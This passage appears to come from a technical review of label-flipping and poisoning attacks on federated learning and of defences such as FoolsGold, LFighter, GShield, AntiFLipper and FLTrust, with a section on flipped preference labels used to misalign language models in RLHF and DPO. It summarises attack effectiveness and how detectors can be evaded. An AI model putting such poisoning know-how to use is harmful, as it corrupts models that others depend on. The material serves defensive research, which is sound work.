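| Dataset | Flipped labels, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 2.0 points | 10.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Purchase | 0.1 points | 9.0 points |

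The conflicting FEMNIST figures in the results section reverse the order, but manipulated updates would still do about four times as much damage per malicious client. The introduction's figures put this at about 50 times. Since 0.01% of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients is a tenth of a client, the simulation presumably used an average rate of attack instead of a fixed group of attackers.

The real gap is probably larger than the table suggests. Under plain averaging, one manipulated update is enough to stop the model from learning further. The measured losses are moderate because attack impact counts only the best round of the run, and an attack cannot affect the rounds before it begins. In the FEMNIST simulation, a model poisoner would take part in only two or three of the 500 rounds, so the model could become fairly accurate before the first one. An operator who released the model from the last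 round could end up with a useless one. By contrast, honest clients can repair much of the damage from a round with flipped labels.

Much of this advantage comes from the size of the updates, so limiting their size removes most of it. With robust aggregation and realistic numbers of attackers, neither kind of attack reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point. The researchers also ran 5,000 rounds in which 0.1% of clients sent manipulated updates. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm bounding fell by less than 5 points.

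Attackers can also use manipulated updates to strengthen a targeted attack or a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a backdoor in a next-word predictor that succeeded more than 90% of the time, and a single attacker who could always make a model misclassify one chosen example. Both attacks were against systems that used plain averaging. They succeeded far more often than a plain label flip does with few attackers, but they require control of the software on the device.

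### Altered inputs in network data

Nowroozi and colleagues compared label flipping with feature poisoning, in which the attacker changes input values and leaves the labels unchanged. They altered the column of the traffic records that contributed most to the classification. They conclude that label flipping failed but feature poisoning succeeded without being noticed. With 1% of the CIC data altered, for example, they report an accuracy of 96.4% and an attack success rate of 96.3%.

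This outcome is largely due to how the researchers scored the attacks. As explained earlier, accuracy and ASR add up to one for their label flips, so a flip can't score high on both. For feature poisoning, the two figures are within 3.4 points of each other in all 13 runs. To calculate this ASR, the researchers changed the chosen column in the test data, but they don't mention changing the labels. If the labels stayed the same, the "success rate" is the model's accuracy on altered records, and a high value means the alteration caused few errors.

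Other results support that reading. With 25% of the CIC data altered, accuracy was 96.8%, the same as without an attack. On UNSW, accuracy was higher than without an attack in eight of nine runs. The published version describes ten clients and the earlier version two, yet their label-flipping accuracies on CIC are the same. This comparison is therefore not evidence that feature poisoning is the stronger attack.

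### Backdoors made only of labels

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, provide the strongest evidence that wrong labels can be powerful. They planted backdoors in centrally trained image classifiers by changing only the training labels. The attacker, who might be a group of crowd workers labelling the pictures, uses an optimisation method to choose which labels to change.

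In the main experiment, the attacker wanted the model to classify trucks as deer when the picture contained a trigger. The table shows the share of triggered test trucks that the model classified as deer after training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures.

| Labels changed | Faint wave over the picture | Patches in the corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
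| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

Most of the difference came from choosing which labels to change. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer, which is a plain flip, they needed about ten times as many labels for a successful backdoor as with selected labels. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of data poisoning, researchers had already shown that chosen flips work on linear classifiers whose inner workings the attacker can't see.

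The result is less reliable for some triggers and models. Three altered pixels never worked well as a trigger. With the wave trigger and 1,000 changed labels, success fell to 48.0% on another type of network. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated part of the work with 1,500 changed labels. They reproduced the result for the wave trigger, averaging 99.7% success over three runs. For a patch trigger, they got 32.4% in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%.

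The flips are also concentrated in one class, which the small percentages don't show. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips fell on trucks. The flips therefore changed only 3% of all labels but 26% of the truck labels, a share at which plain flips already do noticeable harm. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points in the original experiment with the wave, but in a test set with ten equally common classes, that drop could come entirely from a 25-point loss in recall for trucks. The attack may therefore do more harm on ordinary pictures than the overall figure suggests.

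A malicious client in federated learning is in a worse position than these attackers because it can change only its own labels and doesn't see the other clients' images. Jha and colleagues found that their attack weakened gradually as the attacker knew less of the training data, and that knowing the data mattered more than knowing the type of network. When the victim trained only the last layer of a large pretrained network, 1,500 label changes designed for a much smaller network achieved a 40% success rate. Their experiments did not include federated training, so the near-perfect success rates do not predict how well the attack would work there.

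### False clients

A single attacker can also join a federated system under many identities, known as sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed that a few sybils may be enough for an attack to succeed. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit. Each sybil held only images of the digit 1 labeled "7".

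| False clients | Share of all clients | Recall for the digit 1 | ASR | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 9% | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

These plain flips, made without selection, let two false clients almost completely replace the correct answer. The result still fits the threshold well, because all clients had equal influence and only one honest client held any 1s. With one false client, wrong and right labels had equal weight, and about a third of the 1s changed class. With two, the wrong labels had two thirds of the weight, and nearly all the 1s changed class.

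As Fung and colleagues point out, attackers have to outweigh the honest clients that hold the attacked class, however many other clients there are. If all ten honest clients had held 1s, the attacker would probably have needed more false clients. Creating them may be easy, though, if the operator can't verify its clients. Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, finds these false clients by their similarity to one another.

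### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers often train language models on human preferences. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Some developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. A flipped label marks the worse answer as the better one. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that flips labels only for comparisons on a chosen topic, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

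*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that in a simplified version of DPO, a flip always changes the gradient by the same amount. Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, $\beta$ a fixed training setting, and $\sigma$ the model's probability that the preferred answer is better. (The simplification is that the model's scores are a weighted sum of fixed features.) The gradient is $\beta(\sigma-1)v$ with the honest label and $\beta\sigma v$ with the flipped one, so

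$$\beta\sigma v - \beta(\sigma-1)v = \beta v$$

The probability cancels out, so the effect of each flip on the gradient doesn't depend on how far training has progressed. The same is true at the output of an ordinary classifier, where relabelling an airplane as a bird always adds 1 to the gradient for "airplane" and subtracts 1 from the gradient for "bird".

An attacker who selects which labels to flip can make all the flips push towards their goal. Random flips mainly weaken the preferences in the honest labels, and their effects in other directions tend to cancel. If every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, $v$ has length at most 2, and flipping $K$ of $N$ comparisons can change the average gradient by at most $2\beta K/N$, however the attacker chooses them.

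Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, prove limits on the number of flips needed to reach a given goal. When a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, many different sets of flips produce the same reward model, and some are much smaller than others. Their method can therefore often reduce the number of flips in an existing attack without changing its effect. The theory assumes that the attacker has access to the whole labelled dataset and treats labels as adjustable probabilities. In experiments with actual labels, the method still reduced the number of flips significantly.

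They also cite earlier experiments in which flipped preferences misled training and existing defences gave limited protection. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, likewise conclude that targeted flips can easily manipulate DPO. They note that most existing robust methods deal with random mistakes or shifts in the data. Such methods may therefore fail against an annotator who flips labels deliberately.

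### Which claims of weakness apply only to plain flips

The claim that an attacker must relabel a large part of a class applies to plain label flips tested on ordinary inputs. It doesn't hold when the attacker selects which labels to flip and the model is tested on inputs with a trigger, where changing 1% of all labels was sometimes enough. It also may not hold for rare kinds of input, because a few wrong labels can be a majority of the labels for those inputs.

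Only plain flips, also, need almost no skill. The attackers who achieved near-perfect success by changing 2% of labels had to train their own models and needed access to much of the training data. It would be misleading to suggest that one attack is both as easy as plain flipping and as successful as changing selected labels.

Fung and colleagues' fake clients succeeded with plain label flips, so whether attackers are too few to matter depends on the operator's identity checks, not on how the attackers choose labels.

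Label flipping is weaker than model poisoning, even when the attacker chooses the labels, because an attacker who can rewrite updates can send the same update that label flipping would produce or a more harmful one.

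## Detecting label flipping from clients' updates

The server never receives clients' labels, but it does receive the parameter changes those labels cause. A flipped label changes some parameters much more than others, and researchers have used this to pick out malicious clients since 2016. How well a detector works depends on both its detection rate (the share of malicious clients it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of honest clients it flags), but few papers report both.

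### The mark on the output layer

Suppose a fairly well-trained model gives an image from the source class a probability of 0.90 for the source class, 0.05 for the target class and 0.05 for one other class. By the formula derived earlier, the gradient at the three outputs is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) with the correct label and (0.90, −0.95, 0.05) with the flipped one. The flipped gradient is about eleven times as long, has the opposite sign at the source and target outputs, and is unchanged at the third.

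The contrast depends on how good the model is:

| Probabilities (source, target, other) | Length, correct label | Length, flipped label | Ratio | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (new model) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 120° |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 11 | 147° |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.012 | 1.40 | 115 | 150° |
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 (misled model) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 169° |

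In a new model, the two gradients are equally long, but the flipped one stands out more as the model improves. In the last row, the attack has already partly misled the model. Honest clients also have a lot to correct, so length is a poor clue, but the two gradients point in almost opposite directions. Jebreel and colleagues add that errors on the other classes shrink during training because all clients agree about those classes, while errors on the attacked classes stay large.

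The server receives only the combined effect of all of a client's examples, which weakens the signal. Each flipped label shifts the gradient by 1 at both attacked outputs, so if 100 of a client's 1,000 pictures belong to the source class, flipping them all changes the client's average gradient by 0.1 at each output. If only 10 do, the change is 0.01. With a new model, ten equally common classes and IID data, the average gradient at one output also varies between honest clients of this size, with a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so a change of 0.01 would look like chance, while 0.1 would be obvious.

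Looking at the right parameters helps. In one experiment, Jebreel and colleagues had the same client train twice on CIFAR-10, once honestly and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. They used ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, and compared the two updates:

| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
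| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Source and target outputs only | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| Other eight outputs | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

The two whole updates were nearly identical, while the parameters for cats and dogs pointed in clearly different directions. These figures are only a rough guide. The last two rows should combine to give the output layer's length, but they give 60 and 92 instead of 73 and 100. The whole update is also almost 5,000 times as long as its output-layer part, far more than the number of parameters would suggest. The whole update may include other stored quantities, such as running statistics, that hide the attack's effect.

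### Auror and FoolsGold

The earliest of these detectors is Auror (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), designed for systems in which users train a model together without pooling their data. It looks for parameters whose values separate clients into two distinct groups and treats clients that keep appearing in the smaller group as malicious. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Without a defence, attackers who poisoned 10% of the training data could make the model misclassify their chosen examples 99% of the time. With Auror, accuracy fell by only 3% when 30% of users were malicious. Jebreel and colleagues object that Auror assumes IID data and requires advance knowledge of how the training data are distributed.

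FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues built against fake clients, looks for clients whose updates are too similar, unlike Auror, which looks for a minority that differs from the rest. An attacker's fake clients send similar updates because they all push the model towards the same goal, while honest clients' updates vary with their data. FoolsGold therefore needs neither trusted data nor a limit on the number of attackers.

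For every pair of clients, the server calculates the cosine similarity of their accumulated updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The more closely a client resembles the client most similar to it, the less weight its update receives. A step called pardoning protects honest clients that resemble an attacker. Suppose an honest client is most similar to a fake client, with a similarity of 0.60, and the fake client's own highest similarity to another client is 0.99. FoolsGold multiplies the 0.60 by 0.60/0.99, which lowers it to 0.36. It then rescales the weights so that the most trusted client has a weight of 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest.

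*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises FoolsGold because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and the server needs enough memory to store their models. A hundred clients require 4,950 pairwise comparisons, and a thousand require 499,500. FoolsGold also has difficulty catching a lone attacker, since no other attacker is sending similar updates.

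FoolsGold can also backfire when honest clients' updates are too similar. Jebreel and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, which they divided at random among 100 clients. FoolsGold penalised the honest updates for their similarity and let some of the attackers' updates through. The ASR rose to nearly 100%, much higher than with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, where pictures within a class vary more, FoolsGold generally worked well with IID data.

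### Tolpegin and colleagues' plots

Tolpegin and colleagues were looking for label flippers specifically, so they examined only the parameters that feed the source class's output. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Subtract the shared model from the model that each client returned.
2. Keep only the parameters connected to the output for the suspected source class.
3. Collect these values from many rounds and standardise them, so that every parameter has a mean of zero and the same spread.
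4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most, and keep the top two. Each update is now a point on a flat plot.
5. Look for separate clusters.

A server that doesn't know the source class has to repeat this for every class, which means ten plots for CIFAR-10. It can make them in parallel, and each plot covers every possible target class.

The researchers plotted clients' updates for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious. In all eight plots, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even though each plot combined updates from about 190 rounds, during which the model changed a lot.

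Combining so many rounds probably helped. With five clients per round, 190 rounds produce 950 updates, and a single malicious client among 50 contributes about 19 of them. Those 19 points can form a cluster, but any one round contains at most one of them, which could equally have come from an unusual honest client. Tolpegin and colleagues suggest running the check before the server combines the updates in each round, but their plots don't show how well that would work early in training.

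The paper doesn't include a rule for deciding which points are malicious, so it reports no detection rate or false-positive rate. It also doesn't measure the method's running time. The plots mark malicious and honest updates with different symbols, which makes the clusters easier to see than they would be for an operator who doesn't know which are which. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (2023) cites a 2021 follow-up that replaces visual inspection with two steps. It first applies a variant of PCA that can handle curved patterns, then uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of groups.

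### Jebreel and colleagues' clustering

Jebreel and colleagues automated both the choice of classes and the decision. Their method works as follows when clients hold several classes each:

1. For each client, measure the length of the gradient at every output. Add up these lengths across clients and take the two outputs with the largest totals as the suspected source and target.
2. Keep only the parameters connected to those two outputs.
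3. Use k-means to sort the clients into two clusters.
4. For each client, find the largest angle between its gradient and any other in the same cluster. Average these angles to measure how spread out the cluster is.
5. Multiply each cluster's spread by its share of the clients. Discard the cluster with the lower score and average the remaining updates as usual.

The score favours discarding a small, tight cluster, because attackers who make the same flip send similar updates. If 70 honest clients had a spread of 60° and 30 attackers had a spread of 40°, the scores would be 42 and 12, so the server would discard the attackers. With 50 of each, the scores would be 30 and 20, and the server would still discard the attackers.

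The procedure always discards a cluster, so it excludes honest clients even when there is no attack. A cluster with one member has no spread, so it always gets the lower score. An honest client with very unusual data could form such a cluster, and the server would then discard that client and keep the attackers. When each client holds only one class, Jebreel and colleagues use a different algorithm that can form more than two clusters.

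They tested the method with up to 50% of clients malicious:

| Dataset | Clients | Model parameters | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 22,000 | 7 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour pictures) | 20 | 11 million | Dog → cat |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 20 | 12 million | Positive → negative |

With the small MNIST model and IID data, most defences worked equally well until 40% of clients were malicious. At 50%, only this method and Multi-Krum still did. The differences were larger on CIFAR-10, where the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all got worse as the number of attackers rose. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, since those rules compare whole updates. They report that their method excluded every attacker and kept every honest client on IID CIFAR-10 data, even with half of the clients malicious. On the film reviews, FoolsGold did about as well as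 their method, because with only two classes all output parameters are relevant to the attack and choosing among them brings no advantage.

The paper shows attack success rate and accuracy mainly in charts and has no table of detection or false-positive rates. It does give exact figures for how much source-class recall varied during training, measured as the standard deviation over the rounds divided by the mean. On IID CIFAR-10 data without an attack, the value was 0.13 with plain averaging. With 40% of clients malicious, it was 0.26 with plain averaging, 0.31 with the median, 1.25 with Multi-Krum and 0.14 with the new clustering method, nearly the same as without an attack.

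The method is now better known as LFighter, its name in the 2024 journal version. Jebreel's code for *LFighter* covers the same three datasets, with up to 40% of clients malicious. On the two large models, the original method took less time than any other defence except FoolsGold. *Edge-Assisted Label-Flipping Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2024) also uses the final layer's gradients but runs the check on computers near the clients instead of in a distant data centre. It reports shorter delays and more accurate detection than cloud-based methods.

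### Combining evidence from several rounds

A detector that is only slightly better than chance in one period can become reliable if the server combines results from many periods. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa, 2023) uses this idea. In each round, the server compares the change in a client's parameters with the median change among the other clients and records the largest difference in any single parameter. It averages these differences over a period of a few rounds and votes against the client if the average exceeds a threshold. The server ignores a client's updates while more than half of all votes so far are against that client, but it keeps checking them so that the client can be readmitted.

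Suppose each vote has a 70% chance of going against an attacker and a 20% chance of going against an honest client. If the votes are independent, a majority of 11 votes catches the attacker 92% of the time and excludes the honest client 1% of the time. Shalom and colleagues prove that if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong for both kinds of client, the server eventually ignores all attackers and no honest clients. Their proof that suitable thresholds exist assumes IID data and an honest majority.

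Shalom and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with 5, 10 or 20 clients, one of them malicious. The attacker sent a mixture of an honest update and a model trained in advance on flipped labels, which is model poisoning rather than plain label flipping. The honest part shrank from 100% at the start to 50% after three steps and 10% after 99. In 100 runs with detection on, the model converged well. Shalom and colleagues measured only the model's error rate, so they give no detection or false-positive rates. They also don't report the threshold they used or the running time.

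*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses early rounds to learn what honest updates look like. For the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server assumes there are no attackers. It calculates the cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, sorts the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. The mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster become the baseline. In later rounds, the server excludes any client whose similarity is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. If honest similarities follow a normal distribution, this limit determines the false-positive rate. For example, a limit of 1.96 would exclude about 5% of honest clients in every round.

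Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients on two network-traffic datasets and two image datasets, all non-IID. The table shows source-class recall on CIC-Darknet2020, one of the traffic datasets, after five attack-free rounds. It compares GShield with Krum, trimmed mean, the median and FLAME, which clusters updates and adds noise.

| Malicious clients | Other four methods | GShield |
|---|---|---|
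| 5% | 15% to 36% | 79% |
| 10% | 60% to 80% | 88% |
| 15% | 27% to 53% | 89% |
| 20% | 1% | 83% |
| 25% | 0% | 77% |

The paper's headline claim, an improvement of 43% to 65% for the attacked class, comes from the first row. That row is an odd choice, because the other methods did much better when the number of attackers doubled. Something other than the number of attackers must have affected the result, perhaps which clients happened to be malicious. GShield's advantage at 25% is more convincing, since it also had the highest recall on the other three datasets, about 4 to 24 points above the next best method.

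GShield took 0.12 to 0.36 seconds, compared with 0.40 to 1.86 for FLAME and less than 0.04 for the median. Sameera and colleagues report no detection or false-positive rates. They introduced the attackers only after the attack-free rounds. An attacker who joins at the start would influence the baseline, and the experiments don't show how much harm that would do.

### AntiFLipper: accuracy reports from clients

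At the start of each round, *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has every client test the shared model on its own labelled data and report the accuracy, rather than examining the client's update. A model trained mainly on correct labels should score badly on flipped ones.

All clients start with equal trust values that add up to 1. If a client's accuracy is below the average, the server lowers its trust by 0.1 times the squared difference, and if it is above the average, the server raises its trust by that amount. The server then rescales the trust values to add up to 1 again and uses them as weights in the average. From the third round on, it counts the rounds in which a client's trust is below 0.0005, and after six such rounds it excludes the client permanently.

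The tests used MNIST with 100 clients and CIFAR-10 with 20. In both, 40% of clients were malicious and swapped all their labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). AntiFLipper detected all 40 attackers on MNIST and all 8 on CIFAR-10 without excluding any honest clients. With IID data, it had detected the last attacker by round 9 on MNIST and round 15 on CIFAR-10.

Swapping every label, however, is the easiest case for this method to detect. Suppose the model's predictions match about 97% of honest labels and about 1% of swapped ones. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, the average accuracy is 58.6%, and each attacker loses 0.033 of trust in one round, more than the 0.01 it started with. If the attackers flipped only one of ten classes, they would still report about 87% accuracy, against an average of 93%, and would lose only 0.00034 of trust per round. Their trust would take about 30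 rounds to fall below the threshold. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that partial flips may be harder to detect but did not test them.

They did test attacks that began halfway through training and attacks in only one round out of 15. The model stayed accurate in both cases, but the paper gives no detection rates for them.

The method also depends on truthful reports. A client that can report a false accuracy can avoid the penalty, so Rahman and colleagues assume that protected software does the testing and reporting. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who only changes labels, but it fails if the attacker can modify the software. The method adds only one number to each upload and about 11% to the client's computation, or 1% if the client tests the model on a tenth of its data.

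Rahman and colleagues also tested several of the older methods under the same attack. The table shows accuracy on IID data, averaged over all rounds, and the time the server took to combine one round of updates.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.9% | 5 ms | 47.2% | 51 ms |
| FoolsGold | 0.4% | 9 ms | 70.1% | 54 ms |
| Median | 96.1% | 12 ms | 63.9% | 660 ms |
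| Multi-Krum | 97.5% | 16 ms | 32.9% | 687 ms |
| Tolpegin and colleagues' method | 97.5% | 161 ms | 70.3% | 355 ms |
| LFighter | 97.5% | 120 ms | 70.0% | 468 ms |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1% | 3 ms | 70.1% | 48 ms |

With FoolsGold, the model's accuracy on MNIST was 0.4%, far below the 10% that guessing would achieve, so the model must have learned the attackers' swapped labels almost perfectly. FoolsGold's accuracy was lower with IID data than with non-IID data. This fits Jebreel and colleagues' explanation that honest clients were too similar better than Rahman and colleagues' explanation that FoolsGold failed because honest clients differed.

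The four best results on CIFAR-10 are within 0.4 points of one another, too close to rank the methods. LFighter examines only two outputs, yet it coped with an attack on all ten classes, probably because attackers who swap every label stand out at any pair of outputs. The comparison is uncertain because Rahman and colleagues don't explain how they turned Tolpegin and colleagues' plots into automatic decisions, and they describe LFighter as reweighting clients, although the published version discards them.

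### Screening with a small labelled dataset

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) reports the most detailed error rates. Its method compares clients' updates with one another, but it also needs 1,000 labelled pictures on the server.

An update has to pass two tests. The server applies it to the shared model and measures the change in accuracy on the 1,000 pictures. It rejects the update if this change is below the round's median by more than 3.5 times a robust measure of the spread. It also compares the update's direction and length with those of the other updates. An update of normal length passes if it is less than about 84° from the median update, so its direction needs to match only slightly. The server weights the updates that pass in proportion to a trust score that it builds up over time.

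Shrestha and Joshi tested this on MNIST with 50 clients, ten of which took part in each round. A fifth of the clients were malicious and relabelled every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. Over five runs with moderately non-IID data, the method rejected 95.8% of malicious updates and 9.7% of honest ones. Since honest clients outnumbered attackers by four to one, about three in ten rejected updates were honest. With more strongly non-IID data, it rejected 88.6% of malicious updates and 23.1% of honest ones.

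They don't report how many attackers each test caught, so their results don't show how well comparing updates would work without the labelled pictures. They also make no claim about speed, because one of their time measurements was clearly abnormal.

### Detection rates and model accuracy

| Method | Largest malicious fraction tested | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 20% | Not reported | Not reported |
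| Jebreel and colleagues (IID CIFAR-10) | 50% | 100%, according to the text | 0%, according to the text |
| Shalom and colleagues | 20% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GShield | 25% | Not reported | Not reported |
| AntiFLipper | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Shrestha and Joshi (moderately non-IID) | 20% | 95.8% of updates | 9.7% of updates |

FoolsGold is not in the table because it reduces clients' weights instead of flagging them.

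Papers that omit these rates usually report the finished model's accuracy, which is a poor substitute. Shrestha and Joshi also tested a version that weighted clients by trust but never rejected an update. Its detection rate was zero, yet its final accuracy was 98.4%, the same as with screening. Plain averaging reached a mean accuracy of only 72.8%, so reducing the attackers' weight was enough to protect the model.

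Accuracy can also hide false positives. With IID data, a server could discard half of the honest clients and lose little accuracy, because the remaining clients hold similar examples. The excluded clients may still care, especially if participating earns them payment or access to the model.

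## Detection with trusted data and checks on the labels

Most detectors that compare clients' updates work only if most clients are honest or the attackers resemble one another. A server with some correctly labelled examples of its own needs neither condition, because it can use those examples to estimate what an honest update should look like. Whoever holds the training data can also check the labels directly, but in federated learning that is the client, which may be the attacker.

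### How FLTrust works

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a root dataset, a small set of trusted examples with correct labels. In each round, the server combines the clients' updates in five steps:

1. It trains a copy of the shared model on the root dataset, as a client would. The resulting change in the parameters is the trusted update, $g_0$.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each client's update $g_i$ and the trusted update.
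3. It sets negative similarities to zero. The result is the client's trust score, $s_i$.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of the trusted update.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

As formulas, these steps are

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

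The trusted update determines the scores and the lengths but is not included in the average. The number of examples a client holds doesn't affect its weight in the average, so attackers can't gain influence by training on huge datasets, as they did in the simulations of large deployments.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the trusted update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clients A and B are honest, and C and D are malicious.

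| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 45% |
| B | (0, 10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) | 38% |
| C | (24, −7) | 0.35 | 0.35 | (4.8, −1.4) | 17% |
| D | (−8, −6) | −0.96 | 0 | – | 0% |

The plain average of the four updates is (5, 0), which leaves the second parameter unchanged. FLTrust gives (2.6, 3.0), which is much closer to the trusted update. Client D gets no weight, but client C still gets a sixth of the weight because its update partly aligns with the trusted one.

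Step 3 was essential. On non-IID handwritten digits, the full method had an error rate of 5% with or without label flipping. When Cao and colleagues kept the negative scores, the error rate was 28% without an attack and 90% with one. A likely reason is that negative scores can bring the sum of the scores close to zero. Scores of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.8 add up to only 0.1, so dividing by the sum gives the three updates weights of 5, 4 and −8. Leaving out the rescaling raised the error rate under label flipping by only 1 percentage point. Rescaling matters more against attackers who enlarge their updates.

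### Results with 100 trusted examples

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 30 to 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and a root dataset of 100 examples. The attackers used the static flip, which mislabels every class. The table gives error rates on all test examples.

| Task | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
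| MNIST, IID | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 4% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| Activities from phone sensors | 3% | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| Tissue images | 10% | 12% | 10% | 12% |

Under attack, FLTrust's advantage over plain averaging ranged from zero on the tissue images to 13 points on the phone data. Without an attack, it did 1 or 2 points worse than plain averaging on four of the six tasks.

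A server with trusted data could also train on that data alone. For the non-IID digits, training on only the hundred trusted examples gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, which used the examples to judge the clients' updates.

### What makes a good root dataset

The operator can pay people to create or label the examples. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction. They tried root datasets of 50 to 500 digits and found that 100 digits were enough.

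The mix of classes matters more. In another test, a growing share of the 100 examples came from a single class. The table shows FLTrust's error rate under label flipping.

| Share of root dataset from one class | MNIST, non-IID | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 40% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| 80% | 25% | 14% | 90% |
| 100% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

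At 60%, FLTrust already did worse than plain averaging under the same attack, both on CIFAR-10 (24% versus 21%) and on the digits (10% versus 6%). At 80%, the other nine classes had about two examples each and the CIFAR-10 model failed even without an attack, so a poor root dataset can do more damage than the attackers.

An operator can easily end up with such gaps. If Gboard's employees typed mostly in English, their text would give the server little information about languages with few users, where an attacker can most easily dominate the training data. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone, such as an insider, poisons the root dataset.

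### FLTrust against a flip of one class

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust on their ten sketch clients. The model had already been trained centrally, so the operator could keep some of that data. They used 1,000 sketches, 100 per class, as the root dataset and left the clients, the attackers and the training settings unchanged.

With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced the ASR from 12.6% to 0.8%, or from 63 misclassified circles in 500 to 4. Overall accuracy was 97.6%, the same as without attackers, and FLTrust caused no measurable loss of accuracy when all clients were honest. When all ten clients were malicious, the ASR was 97.8%, the same as with plain averaging. FLTrust only delayed the attack in that case, with the ASR passing 80% in round 9 instead of round 7.

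The trust scores show how the method worked. They are averages over 50 rounds.

| Malicious clients | Honest clients' score | Malicious clients' score | Attackers' weight, FedAvg | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.387 | 0.234 | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.413 | 0.227 | 34.3% | 19.0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.429 | 0.285 | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| 10 of 10 | – | 0.230 | 100% | 100% |

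Every client had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. It reduced the attackers' influence without identifying them. To identify them, an operator would have to choose a cut-off between the two averages, but these averages don't show how much individual clients' scores overlap.

Malicious clients kept positive scores because most of their labels were correct. They relabelled only circles, which made up at most 36% of any client's data, and their updates were otherwise similar to the trusted update. The static flip is easier to counter because an update based entirely on wrong labels should mostly point away from the trusted update. This probably helps explain why FLTrust withstood existing attacks on MNIST in Cao and colleagues' experiments, even with 90% of clients malicious.

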